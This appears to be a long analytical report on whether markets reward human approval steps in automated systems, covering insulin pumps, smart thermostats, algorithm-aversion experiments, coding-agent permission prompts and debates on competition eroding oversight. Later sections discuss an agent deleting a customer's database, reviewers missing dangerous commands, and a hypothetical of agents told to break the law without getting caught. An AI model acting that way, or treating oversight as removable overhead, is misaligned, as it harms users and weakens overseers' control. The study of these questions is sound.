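Truck drivers switched off lane keeping more than ten times as often as emergency braking, although emergency braking intervenes much more forcefully. Emergency braking acts very rarely, while lane keeping can intervene often because a wide truck is close to the line all day. More than half of the drivers found frequent warnings, errors and interventions distracting or annoying, a problem that the 2026 safety ratings now penalize in cars. A third had received no instruction. Their answers suggest that how often a feature bothers people predicts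 whether they switch it off better than how much control it has.

### An insulin pump that needed too much help

Many people with type 1 diabetes wear a pump to supply the insulin their bodies do not make. In September 2016, US regulators approved the Medtronic 670G, the first commercial pump that could adjust part of the dose itself. In its automatic mode, it adjusted the steady background supply of insulin every five minutes based on readings from a glucose sensor. Users still had to enter the carbohydrates in each meal. According to *Current Diabetes Technology*, they also had to prick a finger to calibrate the sensor every 12 hours and whenever the pump prompted them to.

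*New closed-loop insulin systems* describes a three-month study in which the share of time adults spent in the target glucose range rose from 69% to 74%, and the share for adolescents rose from 60% to 67%. The study had no control group.

Many users of automated insulin delivery systems stopped using the automatic mode. In *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Lal, Basina and colleagues, 2019), 33% of users had stopped by 12 months, according to *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery*. Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2020) reports that only about half of children and young adults still used the automatic mode after six months, and that 30% had given up the system.

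Other clinics had better results. The Endocrine Society's *New hybrid closed loop insulin pump proves hard to use* (2019) describes 83 young patients, 16 of whom stopped using the pump within months. The patients had asked for the pump and already knew how to use pumps and sensors, which probably helped. In *Evaluation of real-life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes*, 10 of 71 children dropped out, but average time in automatic mode fell from 78% at four weeks to 63% at six months.

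The reasons were mostly practical and had little to do with wanting to decide the dose. *Closed-loop systems* lists sensor errors, too much work with calibrations and finger pricks, and too many alarms. Patients in the Endocrine Society's account also complained about the pump dropping out of automatic mode by itself. Cari Berget, who manages a research team at the Barbara Davis Center for Diabetes, blamed the workload that young users perceived. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* mentions trouble with supplies and insurance payments, and reports that 31% of one group of adults never turned automatic mode on.

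The 670G therefore required too much human involvement. Much of it was upkeep, such as pricking a finger or answering an alarm, and people accepted setting their background insulin by hand to avoid it. Frequent requests also reduce the attention that makes human involvement useful. In a survey cited by *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit*, about a quarter of parents and caregivers admitted not responding when a child's glucose alarm went off repeatedly.

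Medtronic's next pump, the 780G, also gave correction doses automatically. In a direct comparison among adolescents and young adults, it kept glucose in range for longer than the 670G and produced fewer alerts. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* reports that 4,120 users spent 94% of the time in automatic mode and left it less than once a week. They still pricked their fingers 3.4 times a day on average, so the interruptions may have bothered people more than the pricks. The 94% figure leaves out people who never started automatic mode. Still, more people appear to have kept using the automation after Medtronic extended it and required less of the user.

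### Approval prompts in coding agents

Coding agents offer a more direct measure, because users can choose between approving each action and letting the agent proceed. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the setting. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) compares people who signed up after September 2025 by number of sessions. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

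Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work after an instruction. Anthropic interprets this as users supervising differently, moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in. In this report's terms, they replaced a human in the loop with an override. This is plausible, but users also have more need to interrupt when nothing stops the agent beforehand. In 17% of interruptions, the user's reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

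People who dislike working with an agent are unlikely to reach 750 sessions, so the experienced users may always have been more trusting than the new users. The growth from 20% to 40% could come partly from who stayed. Even among experienced users, more than half of sessions kept at least some approval, perhaps largely because approval was the default.

Anthropic published further figures in August 2026, when it changed the default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users had approved 97% of permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the instructions it runs on the computer.

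A 97% approval rate does not prove that users were careless, because most of the requests were probably for harmless commands that a careful person would also approve. Better evidence of carelessness comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Users behaved quite differently when the agent showed them a plan for the whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. Some of those rejections must have been requests for changes, but they still show people using approval to make a decision. A plan comes once and concerns what the user wants built, while a permission request may come a hundred times a day about a command the user has no strong opinion on. The ChatGPT users who turned off repeated requests about their health data fit the same pattern.

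Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team subscriptions have started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator has chosen another setting. A separate program examines each action and blocks those that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. In October, Anthropic announced it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

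These figures come from Anthropic, which benefits commercially when its agents run for longer. Anthropic says auto-mode users in business accounts complete about 25% more pull requests, or proposed code changes, but this may partly reflect which developers adopted the mode first. The evidence that users bypassed checks is harder to dismiss, because they had to turn the checks off themselves while approval was still the default. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

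## Field and laboratory experiments

Anthropic's usage figures don't show whether practice makes people more willing to let an agent act alone or whether more trusting people keep using it longer. A randomized experiment can separate the two explanations. If people get a feature at random, the groups with and without it are alike on average, so a later difference between them is probably due to the feature. Researchers have run such experiments on thermostats in people's homes, on forecasting tasks and, more recently, on AI agents.

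### A smart thermostat that saved nothing

In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) report a trial with 1,385 California households, recruited at malls, markets and festivals from July 2012. The researchers offered a random half a free Honeywell smart thermostat with professional installation, and the rest kept their old thermostats. Owners of the new device could program temperatures for each day of the week and change them by phone, and the app compared their settings with those of similar households. About 73% of the households offered the device got it. Utility meters recorded every household's electricity and gas use over 18 months.

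Homes with the new thermostat used 0.09% less electricity and 1.7% more gas than they would have without it, but neither difference was statistically significant. The electricity estimate has a margin of error of nearly 4%, so it cannot rule out the 1.3% saving that engineering manuals predicted for homes like these. The gas estimate rules out the 4% gas saving that the manuals predicted.

Device logs from 372 of the households suggest a reason. Owners scheduled 3.7 temperature changes a day, and the typical settings were close to the US Department of Energy's advice. But owners overrode the schedule about 1.7 times a day, usually to make rooms cooler in summer or warmer in winter, which used more energy. Brandon and colleagues conclude that this behavior undid the savings.

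That is plausible, but the trial does not prove it. Nobody recorded how often the other households adjusted their old thermostats, so an override that used more energy than the owner's schedule may have used no more than the old thermostat would have. Households that scheduled more changes than the median used about 8% less gas than the comparison group, but they may already have been thriftier. The overrides are also weak evidence that people resist automation, because households were mostly overriding schedules they had written themselves.

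### A feature that owners left on

*Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of something closer to an autonomous feature. Most households in Ontario pay more for electricity at busy times, and on summer weekdays in 2019 the highest price applied from 11 a.m. to 5 p.m. That August, the thermostat maker Ecobee released software that cooled a house slightly before the expensive hours and then let it warm by one to four degrees Fahrenheit. Owners could set how aggressively it acted on a scale from 1, which effectively switched it off, to 5. The default was 4.

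Ecobee invited a random group of existing owners to install the software. The analysis covers 2,133 thermostats, 1,319 of them in the invited group. In homes that activated the feature because of the invitation, the air conditioner's compressor ran 7.3 fewer minutes per hour at peak times. That is an 88% cut from the comparison group's average of 8.25 minutes, with a margin of error from about 60% to 100%. Across the whole invited group, including the many owners who never activated the feature, the cut was 1.7 minutes, or about a fifth.

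To measure discomfort, Blonz and colleagues compared the actual temperature with the occupant's usual setting every five minutes and averaged the gaps over each hour. Someone who prefers 72 degrees and spends an hour at 74 scores 2. An hour in which the motion sensor detected nobody scores zero. The feature raised this measure by only 0.20 to 0.25 degrees at peak times, partly because a house takes about three hours to warm up. The discomfort fell on the third of households whose members were usually home during the day. They were about half a degree from their preferred temperature between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. The other households saved just as much energy with no measurable discomfort. The saving was worth 22 to 29 Canadian cents a day.

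Few households reduced the automation. Of the 1,151 that installed the software, 76 later lowered their automation setting to 1, and another 100 had chosen 1 at the start. Of the 318 that changed their setting, 45% chose more automation. Occupants overrode their thermostats during peak hours on about 5% of summer days, and when they did, the savings disappeared.

People took control more often than the 5% suggests, because that figure excludes any day when a manual setting was already in force at 10 a.m. Before the trial, manual settings were in force about a third of the time. Many of these owners were already ignoring their schedules. They may have tolerated the feature because they could override it so easily.

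### Why the two trials disagree

| | California | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| What chance decided | Who got the offer of a smart thermostat | Who got the invitation to install new software |
| Comparison group | Old thermostats | The same smart thermostats |
| Who set the temperature | Occupants | Occupants, with software shifting it at expensive hours |
| Price of electricity | Mostly rose with total use, whatever the hour | Rose at busy hours |
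| Measure | Whole-home electricity and gas | Compressor running time on summer weekdays |
| Result | No significant saving | 88% cut at peak where the feature ran |

The price difference matters because moving cooling to cheaper hours saves no money if every hour costs the same. California homes with the new thermostat did use about 4% less electricity on the 18 days when the utility asked customers to conserve. But price cannot be the whole explanation, because Ontario's comparison group had the same prices and the same programmable thermostats and could have set up a similar schedule years earlier. Most had apparently not bothered to do so to save 25 cents a day, and the software made the saving worthwhile by removing the effort.

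The change was also small, averaging 1.7 degrees, and stayed within limits the household had chosen. Xcel's Colorado customers got a four-degree increase in ordinary events and in August 2022 could not reverse it. The two trials also differed in their samples and devices. Ontario's participants had owned a smart thermostat for at least a year and had volunteered to share their data, while many of the Californians were using one for the first time, and theirs was a design seven years older. Because the trials differed in so many ways, they cannot establish which difference mattered most.

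The Ontario feature lost far more users during setup than to discomfort. About 80% of the invited households installed the software, but only 367 of the 1,319 got the price feature running, because it required them to identify their electricity company and tariff, which Blonz and colleagues think many people did not know. They estimate that if Ontario gave away 100,000 such thermostats, the feature would cut late-afternoon demand by 8 to 11 megawatts at the trial's activation rate, and by 17 to 23 megawatts if half the households activated it. A maker might therefore gain more by filling in the tariff automatically than by improving the software.

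The Ontario trial is good evidence of what owners tolerate once a feature is running. It is much weaker evidence of what people would buy, since everyone already owned the thermostat and the software was an update to it. It also doesn't show how households would react if a utility imposed the same change on them, as California's energy commission once proposed.

### Abandoning a forecaster after seeing it err

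Laboratory experiments are less realistic but give researchers control over what people see before they decide. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 participants in total. In three, people in a university laboratory played admissions officers and used application data to predict how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. In the other two, online participants ranked US states by number of departing air passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same kinds of information.

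In four of the experiments, participants were randomly assigned to first see the model's forecasts and their accuracy, a person's, both or neither. In the fifth, everyone saw both. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or a person's would determine their bonus. The person was usually the participant, but in one experiment it was an earlier participant.

The model was more accurate than people throughout. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's when predicting for students and 90–97% larger when predicting for states. Yet in every experiment that varied whether participants saw the model perform, those who had seen it were less likely to choose it, even though most of those who saw both the model and a person perform had seen the model do better. For example, among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to predict a state exactly, 63% bet on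 it if they had not seen it perform and 55% if they had.

People lost confidence in the model after seeing its mistakes, but mostly did not lose confidence in the human after seeing larger ones. Inflated expectations may partly explain this. Participants who had seen no forecasts guessed that the model would place about 30 of the 50 states exactly, but it placed six. Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the state task with 1,036 people because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results, and they found the effect again.

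In the 2015 experiments, most participants who knew nothing about the model's record chose to use it, as Dietvorst and colleagues later stressed, so the results do not show that people dislike algorithms in general. Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons similarly told Knowledge at Wharton that people are willing to use an algorithm until they practice with it and see its mistakes. For product makers, this suggests that visible errors drive away more users than hidden ones, regardless of how much harm each does.

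The experiments are limited as a guide to a market in the same way as the 1973 rental-car trial of seat-belt interlocks. Someone who uses a forecasting model for 20 minutes to earn a few dollars has no reason to get used to it, learn its quirks or work around them. Participants also had to accept or refuse the model for a whole round of forecasts, but most products let people keep a feature and correct it occasionally.

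### A little control brings people back

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested that kind of compromise. Participants predicted students' results on a math test and could use a model's forecasts, which they learned were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to use the forecasts unchanged or not at all, while others could adjust them within limits. An early draft by Dietvorst and colleagues gives results for this task in a laboratory and online, and for the airline task online.

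| What people could do if they chose the model | Math test, laboratory (288 people) | Airline passengers, online (1,040) | Math test, online (816) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 32% chose it | 47% | 47% |
| Adjust every forecast a little | 76% (up to 10 percentiles) | 75% (up to 5 ranks) | 71% (up to 10), 71% (up to 5), 68% (up to 2) |
| Replace 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | 77% | Not tested |

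The most surprising result, in the last column, is that people were about as willing to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts by two percentiles as when they could adjust them by ten. The forecasts were typically off by 17.5 percentiles, so participants who could change them by only two were accepting them almost entirely. Those who could adjust by ten percentiles moved the forecasts by only about five.

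In the math task, people who could adjust the forecasts earned more, because more of them used the model. In the airline task, people who could replace ten forecasts were far more likely to choose the model than those who could change nothing, but they were no more accurate. In a later experiment, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied, thought better of the model and were more likely to choose it again. Forecasts were more accurate over time when adjustments were limited than when they were unlimited.

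Dietvorst and colleagues interpret this as a desire for some control over the outcome rather than greater control. They also found that people preferred to adjust forecasts made by another participant with no expertise, so this desire isn't limited to machine forecasts. If customers behave the same way, market pressure may favor products that allow small adjustments but not those that leave the decision to a person. Ecobee's five-point scale gave owners more control than a two-percentile adjustment, but most never changed the setting after setup.

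The experiments cannot show how long a token adjustment satisfies people, because participants made a few dozen forecasts at most. A driver who uses a feature every day for years has more time to notice that the adjustment makes little difference.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Other experiments found the opposite of aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, ran six, in which people made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their answer. The advice came with a label saying that it was from an algorithm or from other people. The measure was the weight of advice:

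weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means ignoring advice, and a weight of 1 means adopting it completely. Someone who guesses that a person in a photograph weighs 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 160 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Participants gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm, both when estimating from a picture and when forecasting how popular songs would become and how attractive one person would find another. They still generally gave too little weight to advice from any source.

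The two lines of research are mostly compatible because they tested different tasks. Logg and colleagues tested algorithms as advisers to people who always wrote the final answer and usually had not seen the adviser make mistakes. The 2015 experiments tested whether people would hand over the whole decision, often after watching the model fail. Logg and colleagues complain that other writers cite the 2015 work as if it measured how often people use algorithms, when it measured the effect of seeing one make mistakes.

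People's preference for algorithmic advice shrank when the alternative was their own estimate rather than another person's. In the 2015 experiments, participants were likewise more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. Professional forecasters relied less on algorithmic advice than laypeople did, which reduced their accuracy. People may therefore accept automation more readily when it replaces a taxi driver or an elevator operator than when it replaces their own judgment.

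These experiments don't show which design would win customers, because their advisers are free to consult, appear once per question and never interrupt, unlike Clippy or a speed alarm.

### Experiments with AI agents

Agents are more complicated than a single forecast because they take many steps and a person can intervene at any of them. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an AI agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation, including booking a flight and making a credit card payment. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. The researchers varied whether users took part in the planning and in the execution, and measured both trust and results. The agent worked well when the plan was good and the user was involved where necessary during execution. But users often misjudged plans that merely looked plausible, so reviewing a plan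 was not a reliable safeguard.

This makes it harder to interpret the behavior of Claude Code users, who reject plans far more often than permission requests. Rejecting many plans shows that people are paying attention, but not that they reject the right ones.

*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) had 18 programmers each try three versions of an AI coding assistant. One waited for requests, one offered help unprompted, and one offered help unprompted while also showing what it was doing and where in the code it was working. The programmers were more efficient when the assistant offered help unprompted, but it also disrupted their work. The display reduced the disruption, which suggests that some of the annoyance came from not knowing what the assistant was doing. The study was too small to measure the trade-off between efficiency and disruption precisely.

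Both experiments used older models, and agents have since become far more capable. Findings about performance go out of date quickly, since a check that corrected many of an early agent's mistakes may mostly delay a better one. The difficulty of judging a plausible plan will probably persist, and could grow as plans become longer and more technical.

Participants in these studies also had none of their own money at risk and no rival product to switch to. A company could learn more by randomly assigning new customers to a default that requires approval or one that does not, then comparing how many are still paying a year later. The figures OpenAI and Anthropic gave for their own default changes include no such comparison. Even such an experiment would leave out people who never signed up because they did not want an agent acting for them.

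## Why markets might or might not favor human approval

Participants in those experiments lost nothing when they approved an AI agent's bad plan. Outside the laboratory, a mistake costs somebody money, and so does the time people spend checking. A short calculation with invented numbers illustrates when a customer who weighs these costs should want a product that asks before acting.

### When asking first pays

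Suppose an automatic action goes wrong with probability *p*, and each mistake costs *L*, counting only the damage left after the user has reversed what they can. A request for approval costs *c*, mostly in attention, and the reviewer catches a share *d* of the mistakes. Without review, the average loss per action is *p* × *L*. With review, the user pays *c* and still suffers the mistakes that slip through, which cost (1 − *d*) × *p* × *L* on average. Asking first is therefore cheaper when

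*d* × *p* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance of a mistake, whereas in the earlier autocorrect formula it was the share of corrections that were right.

Suppose one autocorrection in twenty is wrong and takes three seconds to reverse. If the phone asked before each correction, the user would spend a second answering and would catch nine mistakes in ten. Each review would take one second and save an average of 0.9 × 0.05 × 3 seconds, or about an eighth of a second. Review would save time overall only if the average mistake wasted more than about 22 seconds. Excel's conversion of gene names to dates can waste far more of a geneticist's time than that, but users who don't notice a mistake can't consider it when deciding whether review is worthwhile.

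Human review can be worth its cost when an agent has access to a company's live database. If the agent makes a destructive mistake once in 1,000 actions, each mistake costs $50,000, and a reviewer catches half of them, review saves $25 per action on average. If each review takes a dollar's worth of time, that saving costs $1. The agent that deleted a Replit customer's database made roughly this kind of mistake. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results.

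| Change to the database example | What a $1 review saves the user |
|---|---|
| None | $25 |
| 99% of the loss falls on other people | $0.25 |
| The reviewer catches 2% of mistakes instead of half | $1 |
| Backups cut the loss to $1,000 | $0.50 |
| An automatic check first stops 89% of the mistakes | $2.75 |

The example also assumes that every action is equally risky. If only one action in 100 can damage the data, reviewing all of them costs $100 and saves $25, while reviewing only the risky one costs $1 and saves the same amount. On these numbers, asking for approval rarely, as OpenAI's agent does before a payment, is more economical than asking every time.

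### Who pays for the mistake

If 99% of the loss falls on other people, such as customers whose records the agent has deleted, a user who considers only their own costs should turn approval off. The total damage is the same as before, but the user would be spending a dollar on review to save themselves 25 cents. On these numbers, review is worthwhile for the user only if they bear at least 4% of the loss. Competition won't correct this, because a rival product that asks for approval would take up its customers' time to protect other people.

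Liability can shift losses back to the developers and users of AI systems. Srinivasan (2026) describes a California law, in force since January 2026, that stops anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't settle how developers and users should divide the damages. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees remaining gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

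According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries in June 2026 and rejected the defense that users can check the answers themselves. Such a ruling gives a company a strong reason to make fewer mistakes but less reason to add an approval button, since giving users a chance to check did not protect Google.

An approval button may protect the maker more than the user. An article in JOLT Digest, from a Harvard law journal, argues that a rule requiring people to oversee what they cannot reliably judge makes the human a "liability sponge" for the system's defects. A firm might then keep a reviewer who catches almost nothing, because somebody has to take the blame. In that case, the market would favor having a human in the loop even if that person made no real decisions.

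### Whether the reviewer is paying attention

The database review breaks even if the reviewer catches 2% of mistakes. At the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's paid testers, each $1 review would save $6.80. But an automatic check as good as Anthropic's, which stopped 89% of the same commands, would cut the average loss from $50 to $5.50 per action. A person who then caught 13.6% of the remaining mistakes would save about 75 cents per action, less than the $1 the review costs. This assumes the remaining mistakes are no harder to spot, which favors the reviewer.

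An attentive reviewer who caught half of the errors that a good automatic check misses would still be worth paying for. Once such a check exists, the case for human approval depends on keeping reviewers alert, which is hard when the check has already removed most of the errors they might have caught.

People may also miss problems when they approve requests one at a time, because each step may look harmless on its own. Passi and Singh (2026) studied agents in a computational biology laboratory. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, they warn that a small mistake can cascade through a workflow because agents act quickly and across many systems. They discuss checking the results afterward, monitoring the agent as it works and steering it, none of which requires a person to approve every action.

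### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that customers choose between the two designs, but most keep the default. If turning approval on would save a user 25 cents a week and finding the setting takes $10 worth of effort, the change takes 40 weeks to pay off. Many people will never make the change, just as most thermostat owners in Ontario had not programmed a schedule to avoid expensive hours.

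Customers who care about human approval may still find it too expensive to switch products. An office that would gain $100 a month from a rival's more careful agent, but would spend $5,000 moving its files and retraining its staff, would need more than four years to recover the cost. Makers therefore have the most reason to compete for first-time buyers, who have nothing to move, but they also know the least about how often the product makes mistakes.

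Often the buyer is not the user. An employer pays for the time its staff spend reviewing, so it counts *c* carefully, but it doesn't feel their irritation at a bad automatic decision. It may remove approval steps that employees want to keep, or impose steps they consider pointless if its lawyers want a record of who agreed.

People may also value control for its own sake. Four marketing scholars made this case around 2020 in INSEAD Knowledge's *Consumer Autonomy Violations and the Coming AI Backlash*. In one of their studies, customers who believed their past behavior made their choices predictable moved away from the option they liked best in order to feel free. The scholars also cite research in which patients chose a human doctor over a robot even after learning the robot's diagnoses were more accurate.

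If control is worth *v* to the user each time, asking first is worthwhile when *d* × *p* × *L* + *v* is greater than *c*. A large enough *v* could justify approval even for a system that never errs. But the same research suggests that makers can easily satisfy the wish for control. Customers felt less threatened when the researchers called their choices "consistent" instead of "predictable", and Dietvorst's participants were content with an adjustment of two percentiles. A maker could offer reassuring words or a slider and leave the decision with the software.

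The scholars expected companies that ignored autonomy to face a backlash. Their main market example is Facebook, which lost nearly $40 billion in value in one day during the Cambridge Analytica scandal over political advertising. They acknowledge that the scandal was mostly about privacy. Share prices also reflect investors' fears, which may be about regulators as much as departing users.

### Leaving and complaining

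The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes two ways unhappy customers can influence a firm. They can stop buying, which he calls exit, or complain to the firm or to anyone who can make it change, which he calls voice. Exit takes little effort, but the firm sees only that sales have fallen, not why. Customers who complain can explain the problem, but this takes more work and depends on somebody listening.

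Drivers couldn't avoid the seat-belt interlock by choosing a different new car, so they wrote to Congress. ChatGPT's subscribers complained about the router, while free users reportedly just used ChatGPT less, which left OpenAI to infer why. When customers switch off one feature and keep the product, they give up little, and the maker can see which feature they rejected.

Hirschman thought that a product may not improve even when customers can easily leave. He had seen Nigeria's railways perform badly although shippers could use trucks instead. The shippers who cared most about quality had left, so the railways lost their sharpest critics, and because the government supported the railways, the lost revenue put little pressure on them to change. An AI company could be in a similar position if customers who want approval steps move to a cautious rival. The complaints would stop, and the company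 might conclude that everyone who stayed is happy.

Customers who leave get what they want, so a market with real choice could support both agents that ask for approval and agents that act independently. Hirschman also pointed out that competing firms with the same fault can swap their dissatisfied customers. If every maker removes human approval at about the same time, customers who switch still will not get it. Bystanders, such as passengers in an aircraft near a drone, cannot switch products and can only object.

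### The argument that business needs control

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor expect firms to keep people in control of AI largely because it is profitable. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". They predict that people will spend a growing share of their work specifying what AI systems should do and overseeing them. Organizations also tend to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a system that misreads instructions should fail early, when its mistakes do little harm.

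Narayanan and Kapoor think that requiring human approval for every action usually destroys the benefit of automation, so either the reviewer approves actions without really checking them or the product loses to a less safe one. They prefer audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can access, reversible actions and automatic shutdowns, with a person stepping in when something looks wrong. In the cost calculation, most of these measures reduce *p* or *L* instead of incurring *c* for every action. Replit's separation of development databases from live ones is an example.

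They accept that companies sometimes compete by cutting safety, as American mines, meatpackers and steamboat operators did. They say this happened because firms could push the cost of accidents onto others and customers could not judge safety, and that regulation ended it by making the firms pay. Liability, inspection and labeling all do this in different ways. In the database example, they raise the share of the loss that the user or maker bears.

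Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is self-driving cars, where they believe safety caused much of the difference in how companies fared. Waymo had a strong safety record and leads the market, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise shut down. The record of Cruise's suspension supports their view. The comparison is evidence that markets and regulators together can reward safety. It is weak evidence about whether they reward human approval, because neither Waymo nor Cruise had a driver in the car.

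In a July 2026 talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan gave a more specific reason why full automation was not yet worthwhile. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he argues that for now an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, handling high-stakes work and running without people. His team found that accuracy rose dramatically across models released over about two years. Reliability, which includes whether models succeed consistently and whether their failures are recoverable, rose by only five or ten percentage points.

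How much human approval an agent needs depends heavily on its consistency. An agent that always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks needs review only on the rest, but one that fails unpredictably 30% of the time needs review on everything. Narayanan said that companies that had rushed to automate were now discovering the costs, including legal liability when an agent deletes production data.

In the talk, Narayanan expressed less confidence in markets than the 2025 essay, which predicted that they would be the main force behind human control. He said companies want customers to use agents as black boxes, giving an instruction and waiting for the result, and called this a trap that would gradually erode people's control. He said that keeping AI from running companies would take policy and politics. The essay also called for regulation, so the change is one of emphasis, but it matters to anyone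 relying on customers to demand approval steps.

### The argument that competition removes people

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks competition works against oversight. He illustrates this with a hypothetical story in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). A company checks an AI system's work carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, "oversight will be removed in the name of efficiency". The company then gives the system vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and power over staff. Companies that refuse to do the same lose to those that do.

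Users can have good reason to drop human review. In the database example, if the agent's error rate really fell from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, each dollar spent on review would save only 25 cents. Review breaks even at one mistake in 25,000 actions.

A firm may also drop review too early, because a clean record is weak evidence about rare mistakes. An agent that errs once in 1,000 actions on average has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 actions without a mistake. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 25,000, a firm would need about 75,000 actions with no mistakes. A large AI company could collect that record quickly, but a small firm using the agent might drop review long before reaching 75,000 actions.

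Hendrycks sees a greater danger in competition next rewarding less scrupulous agents. A firm that tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law gives it more options than one that forbids breaking the law, so the first firm's agent will tend to do better and spread. Customers might not object, because they see the lower price but not the instruction.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that firms with strict human oversight would face "a significant competitive disadvantage", perhaps a fatal one, because AI systems will make decisions faster and on a larger scale than people can follow, and because employing people brings taxes and rules that mostly do not apply to using AI. They also expect people to stop developing skills that AI may soon replace. That would lower *d* over time, since a reviewer who never learned the work catches fewer mistakes.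 Narayanan describes facing the same danger when he is tempted to give AI a task he has not yet mastered.

Their most distinctive argument is that firms serve people's wishes largely because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their labor. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and workers receive around 60% of GDP in pay. If AI replaces much of workers' labor without large-scale redistribution, customers will have less to spend, and a preference for human approval will count for less even if everyone shares it.

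In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies similarly stated that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The statement is about the speed of AI development, so it supports the general idea of a race but is not evidence about approval steps in products.

### Whether rules can keep up

Both sides expect products that require a person's approval for everything to lose to their competitors. They disagree about what will replace those products, and much of the answer depends on whether regulation can keep up with competition. Narayanan and Kapoor can point to a century in which governments ended races to the bottom in one industry after another. Kulveit and colleagues reply that governments are under pressure too, because firms that grow rich by replacing people can use the money to influence policy and public opinion, and a state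 that collects most of its taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. People would then lose the ability to influence decisions by speaking up, which Hirschman calls voice, as well as the ability to leave, which he calls exit.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that how quickly people and organizations change will determine the pace of its effects. That would leave time for the institutional reforms they consider necessary. But they don't want to protect every human role, and they criticize resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

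*Gradual Disempowerment* also depends on the trend continuing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Progress is sometimes interrupted, as when California banned driverless Waymo cars from its freeways. But the state could act quickly because cars in a closed lane are easy to see and it was clear whose they were.

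Social media is the harder precedent, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. Researchers still dispute how much harm its recommendation algorithms do. Competition from TikTok pushed its rivals to rely on them more, and neither customers nor regulators stopped this. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. A deleted database is closer to a car crash, because the owner notices it and knows which agent was responsible. A long series of slightly worse decisions, or a staff that has forgotten how to check them, is closer to the harms of social media, and customers are unlikely to demand an approval step to prevent a loss they cannot see.
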